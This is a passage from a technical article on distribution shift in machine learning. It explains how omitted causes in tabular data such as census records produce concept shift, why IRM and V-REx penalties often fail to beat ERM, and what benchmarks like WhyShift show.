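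In the lecture slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong suggests that this is because the worst distribution such a method prepares for doesn't resemble the states where the model is later used. A method can instead prepare only for changes in a few chosen variables, but the results then vary greatly with the choice. From Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between insurance and income changed the most, but finding this out required data from Louisiana, which domain generalization assumes is unavailable.

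### Causes that the table leaves out

Liu and colleagues conjecture that concept shift is common in tables because tables omit causes. Let U be a cause of the label that nobody recorded. Even if P(Y|X,U) is the same everywhere, a model that sees only X faces

P_e(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X, U=u) · P_e(U=u|X),

which changes whenever the last factor does. What looks like concept shift in X is then covariate shift in X and U together.

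Suppose that in every state, 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates of a given age have jobs. If 20% of people that age are graduates in one state and 50% in another, their employment rates are 64% and 70%. A model that uses only age cannot predict both rates correctly, but one that also uses education can. The test with West Virginia and Maryland works the same way. Education levels and employment differ between the two states, and adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, the accuracy the original model had in West Virginia. The researchers had removed education on purpose, so the test shows that omitting a cause can reduce accuracy by this much, but not how often that happens.

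The move from California to Puerto Rico is a more natural case. Liu and colleagues looked for where the relation had changed by fitting an income model to each place, with the records weighted to the shared distribution, and then training a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The models disagreed widely on college-educated people in management, business and education. Namkoong points out that language matters in these occupations and that the official languages of the two places differ. Adding language to the data improved the California model's accuracy in Puerto Rico.

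No penalty on the existing inputs can do the same. In the linear example, pair C is the mildest form of the problem because the unrecorded factors only become more variable, and the slope of severity on exposure stays at 1. Suppose severity also depends on an unrecorded cause U, with a coefficient of 0.5. U is unrelated to exposure at the first hospital but rises by one unit for each unit of exposure at the second. The slope of severity on exposure is therefore 1 at the first hospital and 1.5 at the second. If exposure is the only recorded input, no useful predictor satisfies IRM, even though exposure is a real cause. The IRMv1 penalty is zero at both hospitals only when the coefficient on exposure is 0, so a large λ produces a model that predicts average severity for everyone.

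V-REx does no better. If exposure has the same variance at both hospitals, and so does the remaining noise, the two hospitals have equal risk when the coefficient is 1.25. ERM already gives this coefficient when the hospitals are the same size, so the penalty changes nothing. At a third hospital where the slope is 2.5, both methods underestimate it by the same amount.

Goddard and Xiang's method can handle such a change if the effect of the label is stable, unlabelled records from the new place are available, and the same input values can occur everywhere. Otherwise the remedy is to record the missing cause or collect labels in the new place.

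Photographs usually contain more of what determines their label than rows in a table do, so someone in another country would normally give the same picture the same label. Liu and colleagues therefore expect strong concept shift in images and text only when labels are very noisy. A row in a census table doesn't determine a person's income, since two people with the same age, education and occupation can earn very different amounts, partly for reasons that depend on where they live.

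A network may still use features whose relation to the label changes, as DANN did on the satellite images. For images, then, an invariant feature probably exists and the difficulty is finding it, whereas the recorded columns of many tables may not contain one.

### Two explanations for weak results

Penalties across environments have rarely beaten ERM outside datasets built to suit them. One explanation is that real data violate the assumptions behind the penalties. Another is that the assumptions hold well enough, but the tests contain no spurious feature that seriously harms performance, so removing spurious features doesn't improve it.

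*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) supports the first explanation for tabular data. It tests whether models that use only causal features do better in new environments, and reports that causal techniques could not feasibly improve accuracy in those environments on its many tabular datasets. It argues that this doesn't contradict the theory, because real tables of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions. It also argues that the burden of proof is on supporters of causal methods, who should produce real benchmark datasets on which the methods succeed.

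Restricting a model to causes can make it less accurate, partly because datasets omit some causes. In pair C, a model that drops the laboratory reading also loses the reading's information about the unrecorded factors. The more causes a table omits, the more a model gains from effects and other indirect signs of them. A penalty that removed such columns could therefore lower accuracy in both the training environments and new ones.

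The second explanation can hold even when every assumption is true. In pair B, ERM beats the causal predictor at new hospitals where s2² is below 6, so a benchmark made only of such hospitals would show no benefit from invariance.

One sign of a benchmark like this is "accuracy on the line", a pattern earlier researchers often found, in which a model's accuracy in a new environment rises almost linearly with its accuracy in the training environment. Where this holds, a method that lowers training accuracy will normally lower accuracy elsewhere too. V-REx lost about 16 points of training accuracy on Colored MNIST by ignoring colour, which helps only if models rank very differently in the new environment. In WhyShift, the linear fit is closest for the two shifts that are mainly covariate shift, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.84. A penalty designed to remove spurious features can do little to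 help on such datasets.

The low R² values for most moves between places show that training accuracy is a poor guide to which model will work in the new place. They don't show that the ranking reverses, because R² is the same for a rising line as for a falling one. Accuracy in the two places could be weakly related because one column's relation to the outcome has reversed, and a penalty might remove that column. It could also be because omitted causes change how every column relates to the outcome, which a penalty can't repair. The Puerto Rico case looks more like one of omitted causes, since recording another variable improved accuracy.

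For tables that compare distant places, the evidence favours the first explanation, but it is mostly indirect. WhyShift trains each model on a single environment, so it cannot test penalties like V-REx or IRM, which need several, and the robust methods it does test make different assumptions. For photographs, where a stable relation between the complete image and the label is plausible, the second explanation deserves more weight. Testing it properly would take a natural dataset with several training environments, a feature known to be stable, and a second feature whose relation to the label varies in training and changes much more at test time.
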